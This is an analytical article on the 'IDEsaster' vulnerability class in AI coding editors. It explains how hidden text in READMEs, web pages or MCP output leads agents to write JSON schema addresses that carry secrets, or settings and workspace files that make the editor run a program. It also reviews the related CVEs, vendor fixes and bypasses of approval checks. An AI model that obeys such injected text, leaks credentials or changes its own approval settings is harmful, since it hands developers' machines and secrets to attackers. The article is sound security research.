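# IDEsaster: Ari Marzouk's attack chain through ordinary IDE features

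## How the attack chain works and what was new in it

IDEsaster is a class of security vulnerability in code editors that contain AI. The researcher Ari Marzouk, who publishes as MaccariTA, described it in December 2025 in *IDEsaster: A Novel Vulnerability Class in AI IDEs*. An attacker hides instructions in something that an AI assistant will read. The assistant follows them and writes an ordinary-looking file into the project. The editor handles that file as it has handled such files for years, and in doing so sends private data to the attacker or runs a program the attacker chose. This can happen while every component works as intended.

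According to the notes for Resilient Cyber's podcast episode *Exploiting AI IDEs*, Marzouk has worked in offensive security (finding weaknesses by attacking systems) for about a decade, at Israeli military intelligence, NSO Group, Salesforce and now Microsoft, and has focused mainly on AI for the last two or three years. The Hacker News reported that the project behind the post took six months and turned up more than thirty vulnerabilities.

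An integrated development environment (IDE), such as Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code), is a program in which developers write, check and run code. The products Marzouk tested add AI features to an existing editor, called the base IDE. The base IDE is VS Code for Cursor, a JetBrains editor for the assistant Junie, and Zed for Zed's own AI. The workspace is the folder or folders that a developer has open as one project.

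The AI part is an agent, a language model that acts on the project by calling tools, which are functions for jobs such as reading a file, writing a file or running a command. An MCP server is a separate program that gives the agent extra tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect language models to outside systems. Some tool calls need human approval, which means the user must confirm the action before it happens. Prompt injection means placing text in material the agent reads so that the model follows it as if it were the user's instruction.

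GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, from August 2025, explains how these parts fit together in Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. When the user types a request, VS Code gathers relevant files from the project, adds the definitions of all available tools, and sends everything to the model. The model replies with a tool call, for instance to fetch a bug report. The editor runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model makes no more tool calls.

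### Hidden text steers the model

The attacker acts first and only needs to be able to comment on a public bug report, put up a web page or publish some code. The AI agent reads the planted text later, when a developer's request brings it into the agent's context.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why a model obeys injected instructions by comparing the problem with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A programmer can tell a database which part of a query is data, and the database will then never execute that part. A language model has no such division, because it receives one run of text and predicts what comes next. According to GitHub, the editor in Copilot labels the user's request and the tool output separately, but the service behind it blends them into a single prompt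 before they reach the model.

Training makes prompt injection less likely to succeed but doesn't remove the weakness. GitHub's tester found that models often ignored a malicious instruction until it was worded more carefully, but that tool output could still mislead GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) measured how often such attacks worked on Cursor. In one of its five development scenarios, 89% of 314 injected texts got the agent to run a command, and success rates across the scenarios reached 84.1%. These figures show that injected text can steer an agent, but they don't estimate how often Marzouk's chains would succeed, then or now, because the trials used 2025 models and measured harmful commands, whereas IDEsaster needs only a file write. Microsoft's current guide, *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, still lists prompt injection among the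 limitations of agents.

The hidden text can sit in several places:

- Rules files, in which developers write standing guidance for the agent. Models keep no memory between sessions by default, so the product supplies these rules as system-level instructions, as *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) explains. An injection here arrives already dressed as an instruction. An attack known as the Rules File Backdoor exploited such files, and *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) sets it beside IDEsaster.
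- READMEs, the introductory documents that come with most projects and that an agent has good reason to open.
- Comments in source code, which the computer skips when it runs the program but the model reads. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) lists comments among the routes into the assistant Cline, with documentation, bug reports and replies from online services.
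- File names. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* is a security advisory about a Copilot version that added file names to the user's prompt, so that a name alone could carry an instruction. It did not work on every attempt.
- Web addresses that the user pastes into the chat. The page behind the address may hold text that a browser does not display.
- MCP output. A malicious server can put instructions in its own tool descriptions, and an honest one can pass on a stranger's text, such as a proposed code change on GitHub.

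Developers who open only their own code have some protection from attacks through a rules file or README, because these files arrive with a project. But attacks through a web page or an MCP server's reply can reach a workspace even when every file in it is trustworthy, which matters a good deal for the existing defences.

Nothing looks abnormal at this stage because the developer asked for the material, and reading files seldom needs approval. The attacker can also use invisible characters. Johann Rehberger tried this against Copilot and wrote in Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* that it worked but was often very unreliable, with models commonly refusing and VS Code usually showing a warning. Hiding plain text in a long file that nobody reads is probably more practical.

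### The agent writes a file

The agent then acts with the developer's authority. The attacker could not have written to the developer's disk, but the agent can, because the developer gave it that power to get work done. Security specialists call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its privileges induces it to use them. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because no repair to the model removes the risk entirely.

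In 2025, human approval often did not apply at this point in the chain. A prompt at every tool call would make agents tedious to use, so vendors reserved confirmation for actions they considered sensitive, and the products approved writes inside the workspace by default, The Hacker News reported. Copilot did ask the user to keep or undo each edit, but by then the file had already changed on disk, so pressing "keep" did nothing. GitHub's tester pointed out that any process watching the file could therefore pick up the change before the user had looked at it.

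Vendors have since limited how agents can edit files. According to Cursor's *Agent Security*, agents can now change workspace files without approval, except for configuration files, but changes are still saved immediately. Microsoft likewise warns in *Secure development with AI in VS Code* that edits may already be on disk when the user reviews them. Anthropic lets its agent Claude Code write only inside the project folder. This protects the rest of the machine but does little against IDEsaster, because the files that trigger the editor's features can be in that folder.

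The write looks like the agent's normal work to the developer. Coding agents constantly create and edit files, so a developer can easily overlook another JSON file (JSON is a common text format for structured data) or changed setting in a long list of edits.

### The base IDE reacts

The editor carries out the last step, and it also runs with the developer's permissions. When a file changes, the editor processes it as it would any file of that kind. In Marzouk's published cases, it then either sends private data out in a web request or runs a program that a settings or workspace file points to.

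Editors act on project files in many ways. Zed, for example, publishes a list of what it holds back until the user trusts a folder. The list includes applying the project's settings and tasks, running automatic task hooks, and installing and starting language servers (helper programs that analyse code) and MCP servers. These features are convenient because a team can put its configuration in the project and every member's editor will set itself up accordingly.

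The model makes no tool call at this point, so an approval system that guards tool calls has nothing to intercept. A person's last chance to refuse was the file write. A log of the agent's actions would show a read and a write, and the harmful event would appear, if anywhere, as routine editor behaviour.

### How this differs from earlier attacks

Marzouk sets the chain against three that researchers already knew. They share its beginning, prompt injection, and part ways with it afterwards.

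| Chain | What the injected text exploits | What does the harm | Where a repair belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed tool | A defect in one of the agent's tools | The tool | The tool |
| Agent's settings, sound tool | Permission to write files | The agent, with its restrictions loosened | Protection of the agent's settings |
| Agent's settings, flawed tool | A defect that lets a write reach those settings | The agent, with its restrictions loosened | The tool, and protection of the settings |
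| IDEsaster | Permission to write files | A feature of the base IDE | The feature, or the agent's access to files that trigger it |

GitHub's post gives a clear example of a flawed tool. Copilot's tool for fetching web pages skipped confirmation for trusted sites, but it checked addresses by matching a text pattern instead of parsing them properly, so a hostile address could pass as a trusted one. The tester used this to send out an access token. GitHub and the VS Code team fixed the vulnerability by correcting the tool.

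Rehberger's Copilot attack needed no such defect, because Copilot could write to files in the workspace without approval, and one of those files held a setting that switched off all confirmation prompts. Once an injected instruction made the agent change that setting, the agent could run any command. Rehberger reported the problem in June 2025 and Microsoft fixed it in August. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) surveyed Rehberger's findings from that month and identified the same pattern in several products, where an agent could use a permitted file write to change its own settings and unlock more dangerous tools.

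The third chain reaches the agent's settings through a tool that should have blocked access to them. Willison's survey includes a defect that could be used this way. An MCP server from Anthropic checked only the beginning of a directory path, so it allowed access to folders outside the permitted ones.

In all three, the harm comes from the AI product, either a tool or an agent that has escaped its limits. In IDEsaster, the base IDE does the harmful part, so the agent's limits don't have to change. The agent gains no new permission and runs no command.

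The line between attacks on the agent's settings and attacks on the editor's features is less clear than the table suggests. In VS Code, one settings file in the project can hold both the agent's settings and the editor's, so an attack on either starts with a write to the same file. While answering a question from Microsoft, Rehberger had also noticed that the agent could write to the file in which VS Code keeps a project's tasks, and that this too could lead to code execution. Tasks are a base-IDE feature, and this observation was in print four months before Marzouk's post. (Rehberger credits Marzouk with apparently finding the Copilot vulnerability in parallel.) *Cuckoo Attack* (2025), from September, described attacks that an agent plants in configuration files and that take effect later, during routine work such as building the project. Marzouk was therefore not the first to see an editor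 feature complete an injection attack, but the post added the general claim that the base IDE's features are a separate category of target, with worked cases in several editors.

### One editor beneath many products

The attack chain's generality matters because many AI products are built on the same few editors. tl;dr sec's *Securing Vibe Coding, Finding Secrets "Oops Commits", Backdooring IDE Extensions* notes that Cursor and Windsurf are forks of VS Code, which means their makers copied its code and developed it separately. Copilot, Cline and Roo Code run inside VS Code as extensions. Each product has its own agent, tools and approval rules, so a defect in Cursor's file search affects only Cursor. But all five share the code from VS Code that reads a project's settings and acts on them.

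An attacker who finds one such feature can therefore reuse the last step of the chain across the whole family, changing only the injected text to suit each agent. Marzouk told The Hacker News that the most surprising finding was that several "universal attack chains" affected every AI IDE tested. The agent doesn't have to be part of the editor. Claude Code can run from a command line and is still among the affected products, because an editor with the project open will react to a changed file whichever program changed it.

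The attack chain works only if the product lets its agent write the triggering file without a person stopping it. Vendors differ on this, so products that share a base IDE may not be equally vulnerable. For example, Cursor's approval rule for configuration files can stop a chain that would succeed in another product on the same base.

### A gap in the threat models

Marzouk attributes all this to gaps in vendors' threat models, their accounts of what an attacker might control and which parts of a product could then do damage. In Marzouk's view, the makers of AI IDEs examined the agent and its tools but left out the underlying editor: "They treat their features as inherently safe because they've been there for years." The features had not changed, but a program that strangers can influence now also edits settings files that developers used to edit themselves.

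The diagnosis needs some qualification for the makers of the base IDE, because Microsoft knew that project files could cause code to run. Microsoft (2021) introduced Workspace Trust, which asks whether the user trusts a folder and otherwise opens it in Restricted Mode, which limits the risky features. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust Extension Guide* explains that the feature exists because opening a workspace could run code the user didn't intend to run.

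But Workspace Trust assumes that any danger is already in the folder when the user opens it. The user decides whether to trust the project based on its origin, normally once, and the editor then acts on whatever the project contains. Agents break this assumption because one that has read a poisoned web page can write a dangerous file into a folder the user rightly trusted months ago. Restricted Mode also disables agents in VS Code, so anyone using one there has already trusted the folder and thereby enabled the risky features. Cursor supports Workspace Trust but leaves it off by default, and tells users that Restricted Mode breaks its AI features.

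Marzouk's "all" was also slightly overstated when he published. In August 2025 GitHub was already testing a version of VS Code that required confirmation before an agent edited sensitive files, such as configuration files. GitHub was responding to attacks like Rehberger's, and the change brings part of the base IDE into the threat model. But it protects only files that someone has designated as sensitive, and an ordinary JSON file is not an obvious candidate.

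## A JSON file that makes the editor send data out

The first case in Marzouk's post starts from an editor feature that helps people edit JSON. Projects keep much of their configuration in JSON files, as named properties with values. For example, package.json lists the outside code that a JavaScript project needs, and tsconfig.json holds settings for the TypeScript compiler. Each format has its own permitted properties, and few developers have memorized them all.

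A JSON schema is a separate document that describes what a JSON file may contain. According to VS Code's documentation, it covers the file's structure, its possible and default values, and descriptions of them. With the schema loaded, the editor can suggest property names as the developer types, explain a property on hover, and flag mistakes. Developers rarely have to write schemas for common formats, because volunteers maintain a public collection. SchemaStore's *Auto completion* lists Microsoft and JetBrains among the collection's sponsors.

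An editor can choose a JSON file's schema by matching the file's name against a catalogue or by following a web address given inside the file. In the second case, whoever writes the file can decide which server the editor contacts.

Editors fetch schemas without user confirmation because developers want the suggestions immediately. According to JetBrains, its Java editor, IntelliJ IDEA, downloads a schema from the public collection as soon as the developer opens a file with a known name. Marzouk found that VS Code, the JetBrains editors and Zed supported remote schemas by default.

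Letting the editor fetch schemas was fairly safe before agents. A schema is data, not a program, so fetching one doesn't run any code. A stranger could put a schema address in a public project and learn that somebody had opened the file, but they had to write the address in advance, so it couldn't contain anything from the victim's machine.

### The address contains the secret

An agent removes that protection, because it can compose the address after it has read the developer's files.

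Suppose that a project contains the database password `blue-kettle-42` (an invented value) and that the attacker runs a web server at example.com, a domain reserved for use in documentation. Hidden text leads the agent to read the password and then to write a JSON file. The schema address in that file points to the attacker's server and includes the password. The editor notices that the file names a schema and requests it. The server's log would then contain a line like this:

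`203.0.113.7   14:02:11   GET /blue-kettle-42   404`

The line contains the network address the request came from, the time, the page the editor requested, and the code for "not found". The server has no such page, but the request still delivered the password. The developer might see a small warning triangle in VS Code's status bar. According to VS Code's *Editing JSON with Visual Studio Code*, the triangle means the editor couldn't download a schema, so a harmless broken link would also trigger it.

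Web addresses have practical length limits, so a single request is better for sending a password or an access key than a large file. However, an access key may be all an attacker wants.

Marzouk also found that the editor could send the request while the edit was still only a preview. Some products show a proposed change beside the old text and wait for the user to accept it. To display the proposed text, the editor probably treats it as a JSON document and looks up its schema as usual. If the user then rejects the edit, the file on disk never changes, but the editor has already sent the password. Human approval protects against this leak only if it comes before the editor processes the new text.

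### Where the vendors placed the fault

The leak requires reading private data, writing it into a JSON file, and the editor automatically sending a request. Three vendors published advisories on it in the summer of 2025, but they disagreed about which step was the defect.

Cursor's flaw came first, on 11 June, as CVE-2025-49150. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-49150 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the cause was a default setting that allowed schema downloads. Anyone who could get a JSON file written could trigger a web request without confirmation. Version 0.51.0 fixed this by turning the downloads off. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49150* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the severity as medium, at 5.9 out of 10.

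Cursor's fix blocks the last step of the attack, when data leaves the machine. It works no matter which file the agent read or how the attacker reached the agent. But it covers only schema requests, so an attacker could still look for another editor feature that contacts the web, and it stops working if the user turns downloads back on.

Roo Code's makers could do less, because their product is an extension and VS Code controls the schema feature. Their advisory appeared on 27 June as CVE-2025-53097. MITRE's *Roo Code extension vulnerable to Potential Information Leakage via JSON Schema* (2025) traces the flaw to a search tool that ignored the user's setting against reading files outside the workspace. An injected instruction could therefore make the agent find a sensitive file elsewhere on the machine and put its contents in a schema address. Version 3.20.3 made the tool follow the setting.

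This fix limits which private data the agent can read but leaves the rest of the attack chain in place. The agent can still read source code, passwords and keys inside the workspace. According to the same record, VS Code still fetched schemas by default. The record describes the fix only as reducing the scope of the damage.

According to the record, the rating is again a moderate 5.9 because an attacker must already be able to submit prompts to the agent. That condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because an attacker can plant text for the agent to read.

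VS Code used to automatically refuse its own agents' attempts to open files outside the workspace. Since the release described in VS Code's *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (2026), it asks the user instead, and the user can allow reads under a folder for a whole session. This makes agents more useful, but protecting private files now depends more on what the user clicks.

JetBrains published the least detail. Its advisory for Junie, CVE-2025-58335, is dated 28 August. The copy at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, attributes the "information disclosure" to a function called search_project and doesn't mention JSON or schemas. Only Marzouk's account connects the advisory to this attack, so a security team that read the advisory alone would have no reason to check the editor's schema downloads.

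JetBrains filed the flaw under CWE-356, the standard category for products whose interface fails to warn users about unsafe actions. That suggests a confirmation prompt was missing, though the advisory doesn't describe the fix. If JetBrains changed only the search function, it restricted one way of reading private data but left the editor's outgoing request unchanged. JetBrains makes both the agent and the base IDE, so unlike Roo Code's makers, it could have changed either.

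GCVE lists two severity scores for the Junie flaw, 5.5 from JetBrains and 7.5 from the US database. JetBrains treated the attack as local, difficult and dependent on user action, while the US analysts treated it as remote, easy and possible without user action. An injection through a web page partly fits both descriptions, because the attacker is remote but a developer has to set the agent to work. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation of the Roo Code or Junie flaws when their advisories came out.

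Marzouk lists GitHub Copilot and Kiro, Amazon's AI editor, as fixed without a CVE. Their users presumably have the fix, but they lack the usual public record of which versions had the flaw. Anthropic acknowledged the report about Claude Code and responded with a security warning, which doesn't block any step of the attack and leaves users to protect themselves.

### What Cursor's fix cost

Cursor's repair, turning downloads off, was the most direct of the three. In the 2026 forum thread *Lack of JSON support due to CVE-2025-49150*, a user complained that Cursor no longer offered suggestions or explanations in JSON files, even in package.json and tsconfig.json. The user thought the decision was responsible but called coding without downloads "truly horrible".

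A member of the Cursor team replied that the only working option was to turn schema downloads back on, and warned that this meant accepting the risk described in the advisory. As a compromise, they suggested enabling downloads only for trusted projects.

The user objected that the per-project switch would do little to limit the damage, because an agent in a trusted project could still read any file the user could. The team member agreed and called the switch "not a full security control". The objection is sound, since trusting a project offers no protection once the agent has read a hostile web page.

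Another weakness of the compromise is that the per-project switch sits in a settings file inside the project. An agent that could edit this file without approval could turn the downloads on. Cursor's approval rule for configuration files therefore matters to this fix too.

According to VS Code's documentation, a schema can be a file in the workspace. A team could therefore keep local copies of the few schemas it uses and leave downloads off, an option not mentioned in the thread. This should also work in Cursor, which inherits its JSON support from VS Code. Someone would have to update the copies when the formats change, but that seems like little work for a handful of common files.

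We can't tell from one thread how many people turned downloads back on. But the fix removes help that developers use every day, so they have a lasting reason to undo it, and Cursor's own first answer was to turn downloads back on.

### A list of trusted domains

The user wanted Cursor to adopt VS Code's `json.schemaDownload.trustedDomains` setting, which limits schema downloads to sites on a list. The editor could then fetch the package.json schema from the public collection but refuse to contact an unknown server. The Cursor team member agreed this would be the proper fix.

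VS Code probably added the trusted-domains setting after Cursor had shipped its fix. In a July 2025 copy of VS Code's JSON component, *json-language-features*, the file containing the text of the settings had last changed in October 2023. The companion feature request, *Add setting json.schemaDownload.trustedDomains*, was online by June 2026 and described the setting as having been in VS Code "for a long time". If VS Code added it between July 2025 and June 2026, Cursor had only an on-off switch available in June 2025.

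It is less clear which sites VS Code's list allows by default, and neither thread gives its contents. The default matters because most people never change it. neoclide's *coc-json*, which brings VS Code's JSON support to the Vim and Neovim editors, has a setting with the same name that allows every site unless the user blocks it. That default would not stop this leak, because users can't block an attacker's site they haven't heard of. VS Code's default may be different.

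A strict list takes some care to build. SchemaStore's catalogue points to schemas on its own site, on GitHub's file-hosting service and on the sites of individual projects, so with a short list the editor couldn't help with some files. The leak delivers data to whoever can read the server's log. An attacker can publish a file on a large host such as GitHub's but ordinarily can't read its log, which makes adding that host less risky. A service that lets customers run their own web servers under a shared domain would be a poor choice, because an attacker could run a server there and read its log.

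The editor must also compare addresses with the list correctly. FreeBSD's *vscode -- security feature bypass vulnerability* (2025) reports that VS Code 1.100.0 and earlier did not correctly check links against a separate list of trusted domains. This appears to be the flaw that GitHub's tester exploited in Copilot's web-page tool.

Cursor had not adopted the schema list at the time of the forum exchange. The team member searched the product's settings and found only the on-off switch and the unrelated list for links, so adding the VS Code setting by hand would have had no effect. The team had logged the request but gave no date. A later version may include the list, and users can check by searching Cursor's settings for its name.

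## Settings and workspace files that make the editor run a program

Project files can also specify which programs the editor runs. The rest of Marzouk's published cases exploit this, and they are more serious than the schema leak because they let the attacker run code on the developer's machine.

### Why editors run other programs

Editors rely on separate programs for much of their work. VS Code finds mistakes in PHP, a language for building websites, by running the PHP program installed on the developer's machine. An editor runs Git, the standard tool for keeping a history of code, to show what has changed in a project.

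The location of these programs varies between machines, and a developer may keep two versions of PHP because an old project doesn't work with the new one. VS Code therefore has a setting, `php.validate.executablePath`, which holds the location of the PHP program that checks syntax, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-53536* (2025). A project can supply its own value in `.vscode/settings.json`. The Hacker News names a JetBrains counterpart for Git, `PATH_TO_GIT`, in `.idea/workspace.xml`.

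Editors start these programs automatically because developers want continuous help. Someone who makes a typo expects a red underline within seconds, and would soon turn the feature off if every check needed a click.

### How a changed path becomes code execution

The PHP setting contains only a location, and the editor runs whatever program is there. If injected text gets an agent to point the setting at a malicious program, the editor will start that program when it next has PHP to check. The program has the developer's permissions, so it can read their files and use their passwords and keys. GitHub explained that VS Code reloads its settings file after each change, so the developer doesn't have to restart anything.

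Roo Code (2025) noted in its advisory on the flaw that a settings file could lead to running code in multiple ways. Removing the PHP setting would leave the others, and extensions can add more. Microsoft's Workspace Trust holds back such settings until the user trusts the folder, but it doesn't help against this attack because agents in VS Code work only in trusted folders.

There is less evidence for the JetBrains setting. The Hacker News lists four CVEs for attacks through settings files, in Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code and Zed, but none for a JetBrains product. It also lists Claude Code, which again got a security warning instead of a CVE. The JetBrains example may work as described, but there is no vendor advisory to check it against.

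### Editor settings and agent settings

The PHP path is a VS Code IDE setting, so changing it has the same effect whether Copilot, Roo Code or another assistant writes the new value. An agent setting affects only the assistant it belongs to. For example, Rehberger's attack turned off Copilot's confirmation prompts by changing a Copilot setting, which would not affect Roo Code because it has its own approval rules.

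The two kinds of setting can need different repairs. VS Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025) reports that Microsoft renamed the setting that approves everything, required users who wanted it to turn it on again, and added a warning on first use. These changes make it harder to switch off Copilot's prompts unnoticed but don't affect the PHP path. The same release also made agents ask before editing certain files, which can protect both kinds of setting.

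The two are easily confused, as in the case of CVE-2025-53773. The Hacker News lists it among the attacks that change a program's location, which makes it an attack on an IDE setting. Embrace The Red uses the same number for Rehberger's attack on Copilot's approval setting. MITRE's official entry, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), describes the flaw only as "command injection" and mentions no setting, though it links to Rehberger's post.

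Both descriptions can be right. Copilot could write to the settings file without approval, and that one weakness exposed every setting in it. Marzouk's distinction is about what happens after the write, while a CVE generally covers the flaw the vendor has to fix. The CVE number therefore isn't evidence that IDEsaster is separate from earlier attacks, because it also covers one of them.

The official entry lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, with a fix in version 17.14.12 on 12 August 2025. Visual Studio is a different program from VS Code, where Rehberger demonstrated the attack. Rehberger wrote that Microsoft's August patches fixed it, but GitHub wrote that month that confirmation for sensitive files was available only in VS Code's test version. Microsoft may have made some other change to VS Code in August, but a VS Code user can't tell from the entry which version is safe.

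Several people deserve credit for this CVE. Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft replied a few weeks later that it was already tracking the issue. Rehberger credits Markus Vervier of Persistent Security, who also reported it. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-32853 · Microsoft+1 · Visual Studio+1* (2025), an entry in the security company's vulnerability database, credits Rehberger and three unnamed people. Marzouk, whom Rehberger also names, may be one of the three.

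GitHub's tester, whom The Stack names as Michael Stepankin, had found a closely related flaw. Stepankin got Copilot to change the command that starts an MCP server, and VS Code ran the new command before Stepankin could review the edit. The test material is dated late May, a month before Rehberger's report, so Stepankin's finding may explain why Microsoft already knew about the problem.

Stepankin's case doesn't fit the distinction neatly. The changed entry looks like an agent setting because MCP servers serve agents, but the editor started the program. Rehberger also pointed out that developers often use several agents on one project, and that each agent's configuration is commonly in the project folder. So although an agent setting affects only one product, another product's agent could change it to loosen the restrictions.

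### Which products let the agent write without asking

These attacks all work only if the agent can write the file without a person's approval. The vendors' advisories show that the automatic approval The Hacker News reported was the default in only some products.

It was the default in Copilot. GitHub explained that saving edits immediately was deliberate, because the agent works through many files step by step.

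Cursor also allowed some of these writes. According to MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable prompt injection via Editor Special Files* (2025), versions before 1.3.9 asked the user before changing an existing dotfile (a file whose name starts with a dot, often used for configuration) but not before creating one. The agent could therefore create a VS Code settings file without asking if the project didn't already have one.

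In Roo Code, by contrast, the attack worked only against users who had turned on automatic approval of writes, which the tool's advisory describes as "off by default". We don't know how many had, but I would guess a good number, because confirming every edit is slow.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55012* (2025) describes how Zed's agent could bypass a permission check and create or change a project's configuration file, which could then run commands. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-32589 · Zed · Zed* (2025) credits the discovery to Marzouk, under the name Maccarita.

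Marzouk describes an attack that needs no click from the user. His description fits Copilot and Cursor as they shipped in mid-2025. It fits Roo Code only after a change of settings, and Zed because of a bug.

### Another file with the same settings

Roo Code and Cursor responded by protecting the settings file. Roo Code added the whole `.vscode` folder to a list of protected files, so users who approve writes automatically have to opt in separately for those files. Marzouk then showed that the same settings could come from a file elsewhere.

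VS Code lets a developer open several folders together as one project, called a multi-root workspace. It saves the arrangement in a `.code-workspace` file, which can hold settings much like those in `.vscode/settings.json`. According to MITRE's *Cursor is vulnerable to RCE via .code-workspace files using Prompt Injection* (2025), an agent that could write to the workspace file could bypass Cursor's earlier fix. The editor creates an untitled workspace file automatically in some cases, so a developer may have one without having saved it. Writing to the file can also change which folders belong to the project.

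OSV's *CVE-2025-58372*, an entry in an open vulnerability database, describes the same gap in Roo Code. The extension did not give workspace files the protection it gave the `.vscode` folder. According to the entry, malicious tasks could run when the developer reopened the workspace, whereas The Hacker News reported that the attack didn't require reopening. Both may be correct, since VS Code can run tasks when a workspace opens but applies many changed settings immediately.

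Copilot's version of the flaw is CVE-2025-64660. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) credits Marzouk (spelled Marzuk), Tarek Nakkouch and AmeenBasha M K. It doesn't mention workspace files, so the connection to them comes from Marzouk's account. According to Microsoft, an attacker puts a malicious file in a project, and the user then has to trust it and ask Copilot for help.

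The table gives the version that fixed each flaw and the date of the advisory or fix.

| Product | Settings file | Workspace file |
|---|---|---|
| Roo Code | CVE-2025-53536: 3.22.6, 7 July 2025 | CVE-2025-58372: 3.26.0, September 2025 |
| Cursor | CVE-2025-54130: 1.3.9, 5 August 2025 | CVE-2025-61590: 1.7, 3 October 2025 |
| Zed | CVE-2025-55012: 0.197.3, 11 August 2025 | None listed |
| GitHub Copilot | CVE-2025-53773: Visual Studio 2022 17.14.12, 12 August 2025 | CVE-2025-64660: VS Code 1.106.2, 20 November 2025 |

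Roo Code and Cursor each took about two months to get from the first file to the second, which is good evidence for Marzouk's point that protecting one named file isn't enough. Both vendors added the second file to their lists, but such a list has to include every file that can make the editor run something, and it goes out of date when the editor or an extension adds another. Rehberger preferred having a person approve each edit before the agent makes it. That needs no list, but it gives up much of the speed people want from an agent.

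Vendors and analysts rated these flaws as high severity. For example, both Cursor flaws scored 7.5 out of 10 and CVE-2025-64660 scored 8.0, while Cursor's schema leak scored 5.9. The higher scores seem right, since an attacker who can run code can also steal whatever the schema leak would have revealed. Microsoft had no record of anyone exploiting CVE-2025-64660 when it published the advisory.

### VS Code's check on sensitive files

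Microsoft released VS Code 1.104 on 11 September 2025. Its agents now need the user's approval before editing common system folders, dotfiles and anything outside the workspace, and users can add their own file patterns that require approval.

The check would cover the `.vscode` folder because its name begins with a dot. Workspace files usually have names like `shop.code-workspace`, which don't begin with a dot, so VS Code would have missed them if it applied the rule literally. That may be why Copilot needed a separate fix ten weeks later.

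The check also had bugs that let an injected agent edit sensitive files without the usual confirmation. The VS Code team published two advisories about them on GitHub on 11 November 2025. VS Code's *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (2025) covers CVE-2025-62222, in which Copilot Chat guarded newly created files less carefully than existing ones. Cursor had fixed much the same mistake in August. The other advisory, also titled *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (2025), covers CVE-2025-62449, in which Copilot Chat did not properly validate the file paths passed to its editing tools. Copilot Chat 0.32.5 fixes both.

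Microsoft's *CVE-2025-62453* describes another way to bypass the protection, fixed in VS Code 1.105.0. Quirks in a Windows file system also let an injected agent overwrite files that Cursor was supposed to protect, according to GCVE (2025). The fixes suggest that protecting these files is workable but hard to implement, because a check based on file names must recognise every way of writing a name and every way of creating a file.

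Even without bugs, the check would have limits, which Microsoft documents. *Review and revert agent changes*, a page in VS Code's current documentation, explains that the check applies to supported editing tools and asks for approval before they save an edit. It doesn't stop an agent from reading a file, and it doesn't catch every write made by a terminal command or another tool. VS Code has a separate check for terminal commands that write files, but by default it requires approval only for writes it detects outside the workspace, and a project's settings file is inside. The command itself may still need approval.

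Users can also switch the confirmations off. According to VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*, Copilot sessions start by default with "Manual permissions", which keeps the confirmations. "Allow all" and Autopilot both skip confirmation for every tool call, including file edits. In Autopilot, the agent also works on its own until it considers the task finished. Sessions in a worktree, a separate copy of the project, always use "Allow all", so a developer who chooses a worktree to keep the agent's changes apart from their own loses the confirmation before a sensitive edit.

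Zed keeps more of its protection in the equivalent mode. According to Zed's *Tool Permissions*, a user can approve all tool actions in advance, but Zed still requires confirmation for changes inside its own settings directories or blocks them. This causes little inconvenience, because an agent rarely needs to change the editor's settings to write code.

Zed also had to fix a flaw in the editor itself. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68433* (2025), from 17 December, describes how opening a project could run commands from its settings file, with no agent involved. Zed fixed this by having users decide whether to trust a project. Like Workspace Trust, this doesn't help once injected text has misled an agent in a trusted project.

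## How strong the evidence is and which defences reach the cause

Marzouk's case studies show three ways an editor feature can complete an attack. He claims much more in the post's headline figures: over thirty vulnerabilities, 24 CVEs, more than ten affected products, and 100% of tested applications vulnerable.

### What the totals count

Marzouk says that the total includes techniques researchers already knew, so the thirty can't all be examples of the new chain.

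The CVE count also needs careful interpretation, because each CVE covers one vulnerability in one product, so a single editor feature can produce several. The three case studies name ten CVEs in five products: three each in Cursor and Roo Code, two in Copilot, and one each in Junie and Zed. Marzouk credits one of the ten to another researcher. Anyone can check these ten against public advisories. The other fourteen may be just as sound, but the post has no worked case for them, so readers can't tell how many depend on a feature of the base IDE.

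The 100% figure is hard to judge because the post doesn't list all the applications and versions tested. The Hacker News names eight affected products and adds "among others". Products also counted as vulnerable under quite different conditions. Copilot let its agent write the settings file by default, while Roo Code allowed this only for users who had turned on automatic approval.

The case studies don't fully support Marzouk's remark that several universal chains affected every AI IDE tested. Only Cursor, Roo Code and Copilot appear in all three. The other products may well have been vulnerable to all three chains, but the post doesn't show it.

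The post shows that the attack chains can work, but it gives no success rates. This is normal for vulnerability research, since a vendor usually needs only one convincing demonstration. The post also omits the injection prompts, which aren't necessary for its argument because Marzouk assumes that some wording will eventually get past any model. Without the prompts, attackers have no ready-made text to copy, but outsiders also can't repeat the complete attacks from the post. The best public evidence is therefore the vendors' advisories and fixes.

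### What the AWS bulletin confirms

Marzouk also cites AWS-2025-019, a security bulletin from Amazon Web Services (AWS) titled *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025). In it, AWS thanks MaccariTA, Embrace The Red and the security firm HiddenLayer, but doesn't say who found what. Most of the bulletin is a reply to four of Embrace The Red's blog posts.

Three of those posts are about Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant that could run certain terminal commands without asking the user. In those cases the agent's own command causes the harm, so the flaws aren't evidence for the new chain.

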